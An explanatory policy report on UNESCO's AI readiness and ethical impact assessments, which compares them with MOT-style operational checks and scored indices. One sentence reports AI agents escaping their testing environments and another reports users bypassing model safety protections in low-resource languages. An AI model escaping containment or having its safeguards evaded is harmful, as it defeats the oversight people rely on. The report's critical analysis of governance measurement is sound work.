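# What national AI readiness assessments show about turning principles into operational checks

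## What are UNESCO's AI assessments, and what makes a principle checkable?

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, publishes two questionnaires about artificial intelligence (AI). The readiness assessment (Readiness Assessment Methodology, or RAM) examines a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure for AI. The impact assessment (Ethical Impact Assessment, or EIA) examines one AI system, typically one that a public body wants to buy. Both are tools for applying the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a set of values, principles and policy requests that UNESCO's member states, 193 at the time, adopted in November 2021.

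*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, describes hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles adopted by governments, companies and international organizations, and the remaining problems of implementation. UNESCO's two tools are an unusually large attempt at implementation. UNESCO (2025) told a UN commission on science and technology that more than 70 countries were carrying out the readiness assessment by November 2025. That is enough practice to show how far the tools turn principles into something an official can check.

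### The Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has three layers. At the top are four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles come next, each with a few paragraphs of explanation:

- **Proportionality and do no harm:** use AI only as far as a legitimate aim requires.
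- **Safety and security:** prevent unwanted harms and weaknesses open to attack.
- **Fairness and non-discrimination:** avoid reinforcing bias, and share the benefits of AI across groups and countries.
- **Sustainability:** keep assessing the social, economic and environmental effects.
- **Privacy and data protection:** protect personal data for as long as the system exists.
- **Human oversight and determination:** make sure that some person or legal entity always answers for the system.
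- **Transparency and explainability:** tell people when an algorithm informs a decision about them, and let them learn the reasons.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** provide for audits, impact assessments and the protection of whistle-blowers.
- **Awareness and literacy:** teach the public about AI and data.
- **Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance:** give affected groups a part in decisions, and adjust as the technology changes.

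The third layer contains requests to governments in eleven policy areas: impact assessment, governance, data, international development, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy, and health. UNESCO explains that values motivate, principles "unpack" the values so that policymakers can use them more easily, and the policy actions "operationalize" both.

The Recommendation is not legally binding. A UNESCO convention needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference and is then ratified by states, while a recommendation needs only a simple majority and no ratification. The adopting resolution asks member states to apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", though they must report to the General Conference on what they have done. According to Right to Education's *UNESCO instruments*, an overview of UNESCO's conventions and recommendations on education,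 states are politically and morally obliged to implement recommendations. This puts real pressure on governments, but they can still delay for a long time.

Other descriptions make the Recommendation sound more binding than it is. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), the manual for the country questionnaire, says the 193 members "signed" it, though it is not a treaty. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says it commits all 194 current UNESCO members to its principles.

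Much of the wording also leaves room for interpretation. UNESCO declined to settle on a single definition of AI because it would become outdated as the technology changed. It accepted that the principles can conflict and left those conflicts to be assessed case by case. The right level of transparency depends on "the context and impact". The 193 governments probably could not have agreed on much tighter wording. A few passages are stricter: nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and governments should not give AI systems legal personality. A public authority should also prohibit the use of a planned system if it finds that the system would violate the state's human rights obligations.

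### One tool for a country, another for a system

Both tools come from paragraph 49, where UNESCO notes that states will be "at different stages of readiness" to carry out the Recommendation. It promises to develop a readiness assessment for states that want one and to support them with a methodology for ethical impact assessment. Under paragraph 50, states should introduce frameworks for assessing the benefits and risks of AI systems. For assessments by public authorities, paragraph 53 adds that regulation should set out the procedure, the assessment should include external review, and the public should be able to see it "where appropriate". In a later paragraph, UNESCO also offers a methodology for evaluating whether AI ethics policies work, measured against defined objectives.

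UNESCO launched the two questionnaires in Prague in December 2022 and published them the following year. It calls the readiness assessment a "macro level instrument". Its questions cover five dimensions (legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, technological), and the answers are used to write a country report on how ready the country is and what its government might change. UNESCO says it does not aim to rank countries, though it wants them to exchange experiences.

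UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is much narrower, covering a single AI project. UNESCO wrote it mainly to help officials who buy AI systems know what to ask a supplier before signing a contract, but says companies can also use it on their own products. It has two parts. One covers the basics of the project, including whether AI is a sensible solution at all. In the other, buyers report what they have done about each of the Recommendation's principles. UNESCO says each country has to adapt the assessment to its own law.

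Suppose a welfare ministry wants to buy software that sorts applications for benefits. The readiness assessment team would ask whether the government informs people when AI systems profile them or make decisions about them in public services. This question is about the state's general practice, so the answer would not depend on whether the ministry bought the software. In the impact assessment, the ministry's buyers would have to state whether applicants can opt out of this particular system's output or challenge it.

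The tools connect at one point, a question about whether a country's national AI strategy requires impact assessments before deployment in certain domains. A government can truthfully answer yes without having assessed any systems. A city council could also complete an impact assessment in a country that has never assessed its own readiness.

### From a principle to an operational check

"Vehicles should be safe" is a principle everyone agrees with, but a mechanic couldn't fail a car based on it alone. Britain's annual roadworthiness test, the MOT, breaks it into many small requirements. The one for tyre tread shows the six things a requirement needs before someone can apply it.

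| Part | What it settles | Tyre tread in the MOT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | What the examiner looks at | The tyres on this car |
| Measure | What the examiner measures | The depth of the grooves, in millimetres |
| Pass mark | The value, fixed beforehand, that separates passing from failing | 1.6 mm across the central three-quarters of the tread, all the way round |
| Evidence | What supports the result | A reading of the tread depth and the recorded test result |
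| Examiner | Who carries out or reviews the check | A tester at a garage that a public agency has authorised |
| Consequence | What follows from failing | The car fails, and without a valid certificate its owner may not drive it on the road, with few exceptions |

A requirement with all six parts is an operational check. This is a working definition for comparing UNESCO's tools with other kinds of assessment. UNESCO does not use it and never set out to meet it, so a readiness assessment question without a pass mark may still serve UNESCO's purpose.

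Each part is necessary. Without the pass mark, two testers who both read 1.4 mm can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. Without the consequence, the reading is only advice. Even for cars, it is hard to find an examiner with no stake in the result. The garage is independent of the car's owner, which is the independence that matters most, but it may also sell the replacement for a tyre it fails. This conflict of interest is one reason a public agency supervises the garages.

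The Recommendation does not make safety checkable by itself. Under the first of its four values, no human being should come to harm in any phase of an AI system's life cycle, and under its safety principle, people should avoid, address, prevent and eliminate unwanted harms. In paragraph 64, UNESCO asks states and international organizations to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that examiners can assess systems objectively and determine how far they comply. UNESCO therefore recognized in 2021 that a measure and a pass mark were missing, but it left others to supply them. The paragraph also doesn't specify who should examine the systems or what should happen if they fail.

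For fairness, the difficulty starts earlier, with choosing a measure. ITU observed in 2025 that implementation is still at an early stage and that terms such as fairness and accountability remain open to interpretation. A bank's loan-approval model, for example, could approve the same share of men and women, or it could make each kind of mistake (refusing someone who would have repaid, accepting someone who will not) equally often for both. If men and women repay at different rates, no useful model can do both. Whoever picks the measure therefore decides what fairness means for the bank's customers, and a text that only uses the word "fairness" doesn't require anyone to make that decision.

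The best argument for leaving some principles as they are is that a measure covers less than the principle behind it, and people who have to pass a test tend to work on whatever it measures. Human dignity may have no measure equivalent to tread depth for tyres, and a bad substitute could displace the judgement the principle was supposed to prompt. These risks are a reason to choose measures carefully and keep the principle in view beside them, but an official deciding whether to buy software still needs something to check.

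### Readiness, compliance and safety

A country's ability to govern AI, a system's compliance with a rule, and the absence of harm are separate things, and a good result on one is weak evidence for the others.

Readiness is the ability to govern. A country is ready to regulate tyres if it has a law on tread depth, trained testers, gauges, and an agency to supervise the garages. Compliance means that a particular thing meets a particular rule, such as a tyre having at least 1.6 mm of tread. Safety means that the thing does not cause harm. A country with an excellent inspection agency can still have many bald tyres on its roads. A car that passed its test in the morning can skid in the afternoon because of how it is driven, which the test does not cover. And many people have driven for months on 1.5 mm of tread, in breach of the rule, without hurting anyone.

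The readiness assessment examines a country's capacity to govern AI. UNESCO defines this capacity as the ability to assess AI systems in line with the Recommendation, together with the people, infrastructure, policies and regulations needed to handle AI's effects. For example, UNESCO reported that Kenya's assessment found 17% of people in rural areas had internet connections, compared with 44% in towns. This is an indicator, a single statistic or question that serves as a sign of something broader. It matters for who benefits from AI, but collecting it did not involve testing any AI system.

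A high score on such indicators would not have shown that AI systems were safe either. In November 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI looked at what countries need to benefit from the technology. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that figures for computing power, models and training cover only part of this. In some languages with little training data, users can get around a model's safety protections more easily than in English. So a government could have data centres, a data protection law and a well-trained civil service, and still roll out a chatbot whose safeguards fail in the language most of its citizens speak. Someone has to test the chatbot in that language to find this out, and the panel suggests using test sets written with native speakers.

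The impact assessment is closer to a compliance check, since its purpose is to establish whether one system is in line with the Recommendation. However, the Recommendation is voluntary and contains few fixed values. Filling in the questionnaire also does not in itself test the system, though the answers may report tests that the supplier ran.

### Why compare a state with an AI company

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frontier safety frameworks, which are their own rules for testing these models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and for acting on the results. The frameworks are usually built around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards or halt. The subject has become more pressing.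 *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on the OECD's AI policy site in December 2026, opens with recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments.

Examining a state is very different from examining a company. A developer can run the same test on the same model a thousand times and can decide not to release it, whereas a country has no single output to measure and can't be withdrawn from the market. Some of what is assessed in a country, such as rural internet coverage, has no counterpart in a laboratory. The comparison is worth making only because it doesn't depend on the content of the questions.

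UNESCO and frontier AI developers turned aims into checks in much the same way. UNESCO started from "AI should be safe and fair", and the developers started from something like "our models should not contribute to a catastrophe". Both then had to decide what to measure, where to set thresholds, who does the checking and what happens next. In both cases, the party being examined also takes part in the examination. An independent consultant or research organization carries out the readiness assessment, but government representatives sit on the national team that supports the work. A developer writes its own thresholds and runs many of the tests itself. The foreword to the readiness assessment is based on the belief that self-regulation, until then the norm in AI, is insufficient. If that is true of AI companies in general, it is relevant to frontier safety frameworks.

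UNESCO's Recommendation offers guidance to companies as well as governments. In 2026, UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation published a review of how 2,972 companies govern their use of AI, which Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* summarized. The review drew on public disclosures and survey answers. Like a country report, it can show whether a policy exists, but showing what a company's systems do would take a different kind of examination.

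## Which countries have completed the assessments, and how were they carried out?

UNESCO's November 2025 count of more than 70 countries appears to include those that have only just begun an assessment as well as those that have finished. UNESCO put the number at "more than fifty" when it released Chile's report, the first in the world, and ITU put it at nearly 60 in 2025. Far fewer countries have finished reports. Governments, UN agencies and news outlets have announced at least twelve, for Chile, Saudi Arabia, the Maldives, Jamaica, Paraguay, El Salvador, Egypt, Bahrain, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Lao PDR and India. The real total is probably higher, because UNESCO has also quoted results from assessments of Kenya, Senegal, South Africa and Indonesia.

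In these announcements, officials use "launch" for both the start and the end of an assessment. According to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026), Kazakhstan launched its assessment in May 2026, meaning it was starting work. Egypt's communications minister launched a finished report in 2025, but it was not yet public at the time, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*.

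Drafts can also circulate for months. A Bangladeshi government website carried UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) as a draft dated April 2025. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) posted the final version, *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), on 23 November. A national contact point added Cambodia's report, listed as OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), to the OECD's policy database only in May 2026.

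For six of the finished reports, something is known about both the date and the process:

| Country | Report | How it was made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chile | 2023 | Foresight, a consultancy, drafted it; more than 300 people took part |
| Paraguay | 2024 or later | Two government bodies asked for it; more than 50 people and organizations took part |
| Bahrain | November 2025 | UNESCO released it with the state's Information & eGovernment Authority |
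| Bangladesh | November 2025 | A draft existed by April 2025 |
| Lao PDR | Early 2026 | Work began in January 2025 |
| India | February 2026 | UNESCO worked with the government's IndiaAI Mission and the firm Ikigai Law; more than 600 people took part |

The participant counts are hard to compare. UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) counts more than 200 people at round tables in six regions and more than 100 in online sessions. For India, UNESCO (2026) counts people from government, start-ups, research and civil society who contributed through five regional consultations. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group, combines people and organizations in one total. None of these groups is a random sample, so the totals show how widely the organizers consulted but don't measure public opinion.

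Several other countries, including Ukraine and Ghana, were at an earlier stage. PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine* describes the public event in Kyiv where UNESCO and a consultancy opened the country's assessment. Ghana started one to inform its forthcoming national AI strategy, according to CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy*. Both assessments may have finished since. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, compiled in 2026, includes them among the published country cases, but it is a secondary list, so their status is uncertain.

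### The missing AI producers

There is no known report for the United States or China, which UNESCO singled out in the foreword to Chile's report for their share of the AI industry. Among countries with a report, India is the largest AI producer. According to ITU, the countries UNESCO has worked with are largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. This makes sense for a programme that offers help to governments that want it, but the method remains untested on the governments that oversee most frontier AI developers.

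The United States also announced in July 2025 that it would withdraw from UNESCO at the end of December 2026. It was not a member when UNESCO adopted the Recommendation in 2021, and it rejoined in 2023. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025) lists budget constraints and the effects of member state withdrawals among the main subjects of the board's October 2025 meeting.

Countries complete the readiness assessment, while institutions apply the impact assessment to single systems. The two are easy to confuse because the European Commission is supporting pilots of both in 18 countries. UNDP's AI Landscape Assessments have a similar name but belong to a separate programme and are not UNESCO readiness assessments. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 of them, with 10 more under way.

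### From request to report

UNESCO describes the procedure in an annex to the manual. It wrote the annex for its field offices as an example they can adapt to the country and the budget.

The first step is choosing the country. A government can request an assessment, as Paraguay's technology ministry and science council did in 2024, or UNESCO's offices can identify a candidate. UNESCO then seeks high-level political support, so that ministries will cooperate, while setting up a national stakeholder team. Ideally the team includes a UNESCO specialist, the country's national commission for UNESCO, the ministry responsible for AI, other ministries, academics, civil society and the private sector. UNESCO can hire a local consultant to coordinate the members and combine their work. If money is short, one consultant may cover several countries.

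At the public launch that follows, senior politicians show their support, UNESCO trains the team, and everyone agrees on a plan with milestones. The team then gathers the data. UNESCO can fill in many of the statistics beforehand from public databases, and the country can update them. If a database doesn't cover the country, the team can use local figures, even if they are not fully comparable. UNESCO accepts that some questions will go unanswered as long as the team can say enough about every category.

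Halfway through, the team may hold a workshop to discuss what is missing. UNESCO expects some data to be hard to get, and suggests going back to the senior officials who backed the project. At a concluding workshop, a wider group gives feedback on the draft country report. This is the closest thing to a validation step in the annex, which doesn't mention a vote, a formal sign-off or a standard the draft has to meet.

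UNESCO then publishes the final report on its online observatory. The report includes a roadmap, written in consultation with the government, of the institutions the country needs to build or strengthen. At the concluding workshop, the team also discusses whether the country should adopt the impact assessment.

Chile's assessment followed this outline fairly closely. According to Indice Latam's *RAM Methodology*, a commission drawn from several ministries used the questionnaire to examine AI within the state. Workshops across the country, a roadmap and a final report followed, and the whole process took less than a year. Lao PDR's assessment took about a year, judging by the January 2025 start date in AI Spectrum India's *Lao PDR sets course for national AI strategy* and the launch notice UNESCO (2026) posted the following January.

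India's assessment took eighteen months and departed further from the manual. The organizers combined desk research, interviews, focus groups and consultations, and arranged the work under the headings of governance, use cases, workforce readiness, and infrastructure and investment. None of these headings corresponds to the manual's social and cultural dimension. Adapting the process probably made it more useful to Indian officials, but it also made the results harder to compare with Chile's.

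### Who pays, who answers and who approves

Most of the money that UNESCO has accounted for comes from outside donors. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, paid for assessments in four countries (Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco), then five more, and is now funding another six. Japan supported pilots in six countries, then 12 more, and six in a second project aimed at Africa and small island states. With the European Commission's 18, the total is 57 countries if none is counted twice.

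UNESCO, not the Chilean government, hired Foresight, and the McGovern Foundation provided the money. This removes one common conflict of interest, in which the party being assessed pays the assessor. Donors have some influence over where assessments happen, as Japan's choice of regions shows, but that is a different problem from influence over a country's results.

The government's role is largest in gathering evidence. In Chile, public officials used the questionnaire to assess the state, and around ten ministries and agencies supplied information. The science ministry coordinated the regional workshops and helped gather the information. It also leads the national AI policy, one of the main subjects of the assessment.

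Some of this is unavoidable, because a consultant can't learn from a public database which officials work on AI governance or how well ministries share data. Many of the questionnaire's questions about laws and policies ask for a link to the document, so anyone can check whether a data protection law exists. But the question about whether the government tells people when AI systems profile them doesn't ask for a document, so a ministry could answer it wrongly without anyone noticing. I would trust the reports more on written laws and policies than on what officials do.

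The manual is also unclear about who leads the assessment. In the main text, the independent consultant does the work with support from the national team, but in the annex the national team leads and the consultant coordinates. If the annex is right, the officials on the team help assess their own government, and the consultant may do little more than edit the result.

Governments also have a say in the conclusions. Chilean ministries reviewed the roadmap before the final report was published, and the manual says a roadmap should reflect the country's priorities. UNESCO and El Salvador's National Artificial Intelligence Agency produced that country's report jointly, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. It is also unclear who formally endorses a report's findings. UNESCO published Chile's report under its own name, but with a notice that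 the opinions are the authors' and not necessarily UNESCO's.

News coverage of the assessments can be flattering, but it is weak evidence about the reports themselves. Al Riyadh Daily's *UNESCO Releases Report Highlighting Saudi AI Accomplishments* presents the Saudi report as praise for a "global model", and MEA Tech Watch's *UNESCO releases global report on Bahrain’s AI readiness* (2025) gives far more space to Bahrain's strengths than to its gaps. Chile's report, however, states that the country had no rules for the public procurement of AI systems and no redress mechanisms for people harmed by them, so government involvement didn't keep criticism out of it.

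UNESCO mentions one further safeguard, a "global peer review" of reports at its 2025 forum on AI ethics. This could be a real outside check, but UNESCO's account doesn't name the reviewers or give an example of a report that changed as a result.

The readiness assessment's funding is independent and its drafting is partly independent, but the government supplies much of its evidence. This is a reasonable way to produce advice, because officials know things that outsiders don't and are probably more likely to act on recommendations they helped to shape. It would be a poor way to decide whether a country had passed or failed, because the government would then have a strong reason to give favourable answers and few people could contradict them.

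### Has any country repeated the assessment?

UNESCO calls the process "cyclical in nature". A country can have its readiness re-evaluated later and track its progress on the roadmap, and UNESCO keeps the documents from the first round to build on. Natalia González, who coordinates UNESCO's AI ethics work in Latin America and the Caribbean, told Indice Latam that future work would include periodic review. The McGovern Foundation's third round of funding also covers follow-ups to completed assessments.

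It is unclear whether any country has done a second assessment. Indonesia may have done one. UNESCO was already quoting results from Indonesia's assessment in 2025, but RRI's *Indonesia Advances Ethical AI Readiness with UNESCO Framework* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the country was implementing the method. This could just as easily be late news about the first assessment as a new round.

The manual sets no date for a second assessment and leaves it to the government to request one. Governments that have carried out their roadmaps have more reason to ask for one than those that have ignored them. If repeat assessments become common, the countries that volunteer will therefore probably look better than the rest.

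Repeat assessments would also be difficult to compare. UNESCO is using the same McGovern funding to refine the methodology, which is sensible for a questionnaire published in 2023. But if the questions change between rounds, some of a country's apparent progress may come from the new wording. Keeping a core of identical questions would solve most of this problem.

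## What does the readiness assessment measure?

The readiness assessment UNESCO published in 2023 has 181 numbered items. Five are general questions, such as which ministries are responsible for AI and what makes AI policy hard to develop in the country. The other 176 belong to the five dimensions, and nearly all fall into four kinds.

UNESCO asks whether a law or policy exists, what it contains, and whether anyone has assessed how well it works. For data protection, for example, the team reports whether the country has a law, whether the law lets people delete their data, and whether anyone has evaluated it. Other items are statistics, usually from existing databases, such as the share of the population that uses the internet. About a dozen items fit none of these categories, including whether the public can take courses on AI ethics.

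| Dimension | Typical subjects | Items | Statistics | Efficacy questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | AI strategy, data protection, procurement, redress | 61 | 2 | 11 |
| Social and cultural | Gender gaps online, trust in technology, environmental policy | 40 | 9 | 7 |
| Scientific and educational | Research spending, patents, university courses | 39 | 26 | 2 |
| Economic | AI job vacancies, company spending on AI | 11 | 9 | 1 |
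| Technological | Broadband, electricity, data centres | 25 | 18 | 2 |

The legal dimension is therefore almost entirely about documents, while most items in the last three are statistics. Many of these statistics, such as broadband speed, access to electricity and research spending, would look better in a richer country regardless of what its government had done about AI ethics.

### Counting the legal items

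The legal dimension is the largest, and it's where a principle is most likely to become a rule. In the count below, each numbered entry is one item, even if it combines several questions. An item counts as "existence" if it establishes whether the country has a law, policy, programme or commitment. Any further detail, such as who wrote a strategy or which body carries it out, counts as "content".

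| Category | Existence | Content | Efficacy | Statistics | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI policy and regulation | 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Data protection and privacy | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Data sharing | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Procurement | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Freedom of information | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Due process and accountability | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Online safety | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
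| Public sector capacity | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 35 | 11 | 2 | 61 |

Another reader might classify a few of these questions differently. The question about a data protection authority counts as content here because UNESCO put it under the data protection law, but it could also count as existence. The efficacy column is less debatable because the wording hardly changes from one law to the next.

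More than half the items in the legal dimension concern what laws say, not just whether they exist. The data protection items are the best developed. UNESCO asks whether the law limits how much data organizations collect, protects sensitive data such as health records, and provides for enforcement and compensation. A lawyer could answer most of these questions by reading the law, and two lawyers would probably give the same answers.

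The efficacy questions are much weaker than they look because they don't measure whether a law works. Eleven of the 13 existence items include such a question, typically worded "Has the efficacy of this law been assessed?" The answer is yes if somebody has evaluated the law, whether the evaluation found that it works well or that every company ignores it. UNESCO invites the team to elaborate and link to the evaluation, but doesn't require it to report the findings. A no is also hard to interpret, since a law passed last year has had no time to produce results.

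UNESCO describes the follow-up questions as a way to assess how effective laws are, not just whether they exist. ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*, a report on the 2023 publication, goes further, describing a tool that "tests the adequacy and pertinence" of national laws. The content questions test adequacy in a limited sense, by listing features a good law should have, but no item establishes whether a law has changed what anyone does.

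For freedom of information, UNESCO asks teams to report only whether a country has a law. In a footnote, it refers them to a website that rates the strength of these laws, but tells them they don't need to report the rating.

### Two questions in full

The main procurement question is whether the country has laws or policies on buying AI systems, or products and services with AI components. A team that answers yes names the document and links to it. Six follow-up questions cover whether anyone has assessed how well the law or policy works, whether officials need special approval before buying AI, and whether there is a list of certified vendors. If there is a list, the team also says whether certification covers ethics as well as technical quality, whether it extends to the agents through which AI reaches public systems, and whether it is mandatory.

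A welfare ministry might want software to sort benefit applications. If its government answers yes when asked whether it has laws or policies on buying AI, a reader learns that such a document exists and can open it. The reader doesn't learn whether the ministry has to follow it, because "laws or policies" covers both statutes and advice. Nor does the reader learn what a supplier must prove or whether officials have ever rejected a system.

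The follow-up question about special approval comes closest to an operational check, because it implies that somebody examines the purchase. However, UNESCO doesn't ask who examines it or what standard they apply, so a minister signing every request without review would count as an approval process.

A procurement rule can also miss much of the AI a government uses. UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), based on work with eleven countries and territories, concludes that many of the most consequential decisions about governing AI happen in procurement offices, vendor contracts and software update cycles, outside policy frameworks. If a supplier adds an AI feature to the welfare ministry's existing case management system through an update, there may be no new purchase to approve.

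A team could answer many of these questions from procurement records. It could ask how many AI systems the government bought last year, how many went through the approval process, and how many failed. If the government can't answer, that is also evidence about its readiness.

UNESCO asks whether there is "a law or policy highlighting monitoring, redress, and remedy mechanisms" for harm caused by AI systems and, if so, which mechanisms. It then asks how effective they are and whether regulators or courts can request information on AI systems and their inner workings.

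"Highlighting" is a low bar, since a national strategy could meet it with one paragraph on the importance of redress. The question also combines monitoring, redress and remedy, though a country could have one without the others. Monitoring lets a regulator notice a harm, whereas redress and remedy help the person who suffered it.

If software wrongly rejects a mother's application for child benefit, she needs to know that software was involved, where to complain, how long she has, and who must prove the mistake. She also needs the ministry to pay if she is right. Answering yes to a question about whether redress mechanisms exist does not establish any of this, although a good answer to "which mechanisms?" might cover some of it. The number of people who complained last year, and how many of them won, would be much better evidence of whether redress works.

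The follow-up question about regulators and courts is better because it concerns a specific legal power that a lawyer can look up. Without access to the system, a court may have little chance of working out why the mother's application failed. But the strength of a power to request information depends on the penalty for refusing, and UNESCO doesn't ask about penalties.

A "no" answer, such as Chile's on both questions, is often more useful than a "yes" because a government can act on it without measuring anything else. But a "no" on redress can mislead, because in many countries people can already appeal a benefits decision in an ordinary court or tribunal, whether a person or a program made it. Such a country could truthfully report having no AI redress law and still protect the mother better than a country with a new AI policy and slow courts.

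### Statistics that stand in for something else

Some of the statistics UNESCO uses are reasonable measures of their subject. For example, the share of the population using the internet is a good measure of how many people are online. Others are proxies for things that are harder to measure, and a few of these proxies are weak.

One measure of AI talent is the number of Kaggle grandmasters per capita. Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models, and grandmaster is its highest rank. The title shows real skill, but very few people hold it. In a country with two grandmasters, the figure halves if one emigrates. Many countries presumably have none, and the measure can't distinguish those with thousands of good engineers from those with hardly any. It also has little connection to ethics or regulation, where a government is more likely to need lawyers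 and auditors who understand AI.

For computing power, one item is the distance in kilometres to the closest data centre. UNESCO doesn't say where to measure from, which could be the capital, the centre of the country or its most remote village. Distance matters for some purposes because data takes longer to travel further, but it doesn't show whether the data centre has the chips that AI needs or whether a local university could afford to rent them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about cloud regions, the local groups of data centres through which companies rent out computing. The presence of a region doesn't show the price or the number of AI chips available.

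The economic dimension contains an error in its industry codes. For one item, teams report what companies spend on AI services as a share of intermediate consumption (the goods and services an industry uses up in production) in the industry with code 62. A footnote defines code 62 as securities and commodity brokers. Three items later, UNESCO uses code 62.0 for computer programming and consultancy. Both descriptions are correct, but they come from different classification systems, so two countries could follow the instructions and report on different industries.

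It's unclear whether higher public trust in AI is better. High trust is helpful if a country's AI systems deserve it, but if a welfare ministry's software wrongly rejects people, applicants who trust it are less likely to appeal. UNESCO gives no target for this statistic or any other.

Weak proxies can still be worth collecting, since gathering them takes little work when the data already exists and a country report can explain them. They would mislead readers more in a total score, where no one could see that part of a country's rank came from Kaggle.

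### What the questionnaire leaves out

The readiness assessment has no total score, ranking or pass mark, and teams can leave some questions unanswered. UNESCO uses the answers to write a roadmap, so it also encourages teams to add information the questions don't ask for and to record the particular obstacles to each policy. These choices are sensible for a tool meant to produce advice, but they also mean that two competent teams could follow the rules, assess the same country and write quite different reports.

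The assessment doesn't involve testing any AI systems, and no item concerns the evaluation of frontier models. UNESCO launched the questionnaire in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which makes the omission understandable. The closest items are about courts and regulators requesting information, and about whether the national AI strategy requires impact assessments before deployment. A country could answer all 181 items without revealing whether any public body can test a model, whether developers would give that body access, or whether anyone has to report a serious AI incident.

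This also matters outside the few countries with frontier developers, because other countries use the same models. UNESCO asks whether there is online data to train AI in a country's official and indigenous languages, but not whether anyone has checked how well a system performs in them. The native-speaker test sets that the UN Innovation Network described are meant to check this.

UNESCO does not appear to have published a revised edition of the readiness assessment since 2023. The closest thing to a new version is the G20's *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024), which Brazil's government wrote with UNESCO's help while chairing the G20, a group of large economies. Its questionnaire builds on the readiness assessment but collects more data on how countries distribute technology and skills. Seventeen G20 members and seven guest countries took part,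 including the United States and China, neither of which has a known UNESCO country report.

Asking whether a country has an AI strategy does little to distinguish countries when nearly all of them say yes. Fifteen of the 17 members said they had a national strategy, and the other two were developing one. The answer can also become outdated quickly. The G20 list gives President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as the American strategy, but his successor revoked that order in January 2025, four months after the toolkit appeared.

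### Would a score help?

Several organizations score countries, and the widest comparison is the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) assessed 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars. This edition broadened the index from measuring how ready a government was to use AI in public services to measuring how far it can "harness AI to benefit the public".

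China's position shows how uncertain such a rank can be. China was 23rd in the 2024 edition. In December 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported it in sixth place, with 75.55 points out of 100. Oxford Insights replaced that version of the report a month later, and the new one ranks China eighth. Iida and colleagues write that even this rank probably understates China's capabilities, because outsiders have limited access to information about its government's activities. Some of the rise since 2024 may reflect real progress, but nobody can tell how much, because the research question and the indicators changed in the same year.

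A country's total score also doesn't show how it did on each pillar. According to *Data Critique*, an analysis of the 2024 edition, Oxford Insights averaged its three pillars with equal weights. The published figures for 2022 follow the same formula. Mauritius scored 68.65 for government, 31.16 for technology and 60.34 for data and infrastructure, which averages to 53.38. A country with a weak government and a strong technology sector could get the same total but would need very different advice. Weighting the pillars equally is itself a judgment that a point for technology is worth as much as a point for government.

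Mauritius was the highest-ranked African country that year and had a good score for data. *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reviewed its data policies and found weaknesses in regulation that the score did not reflect. Kenya, by contrast, scored only 40.36 for government, though its strategy and initiatives suggested to the researchers that officials were putting considerable effort into AI.

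They also found that missing data lowered African scores. Oxford Insights relied on an open data database that covered only 23 African states, and it gave every country without data a zero. A country that nobody had examined therefore scored the same as one that published nothing. It also measured university quality with a ranking in which the only African universities were in South Africa and Egypt. According to *Data Critique*, the 2024 edition instead estimated missing values from the averages of similar countries. This is fairer than a zero, but it is still a guess based on other countries.

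UNESCO's assessment has the same problem, because it refers teams to the same open data database for several items and to school tests that few African countries take. But the team doing the assessment can leave a gap visible or fill it with local figures. Rich countries can have gaps too. The digital government index in OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* has no 2025 data for Germany or the United States because neither took part in the survey.

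AI readiness indices often disagree, which suggests that they may not all measure the same thing. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared five of them and found an average correlation of 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Adding two newer indices lowered the average to 0.33. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart, compared with four for the United States.

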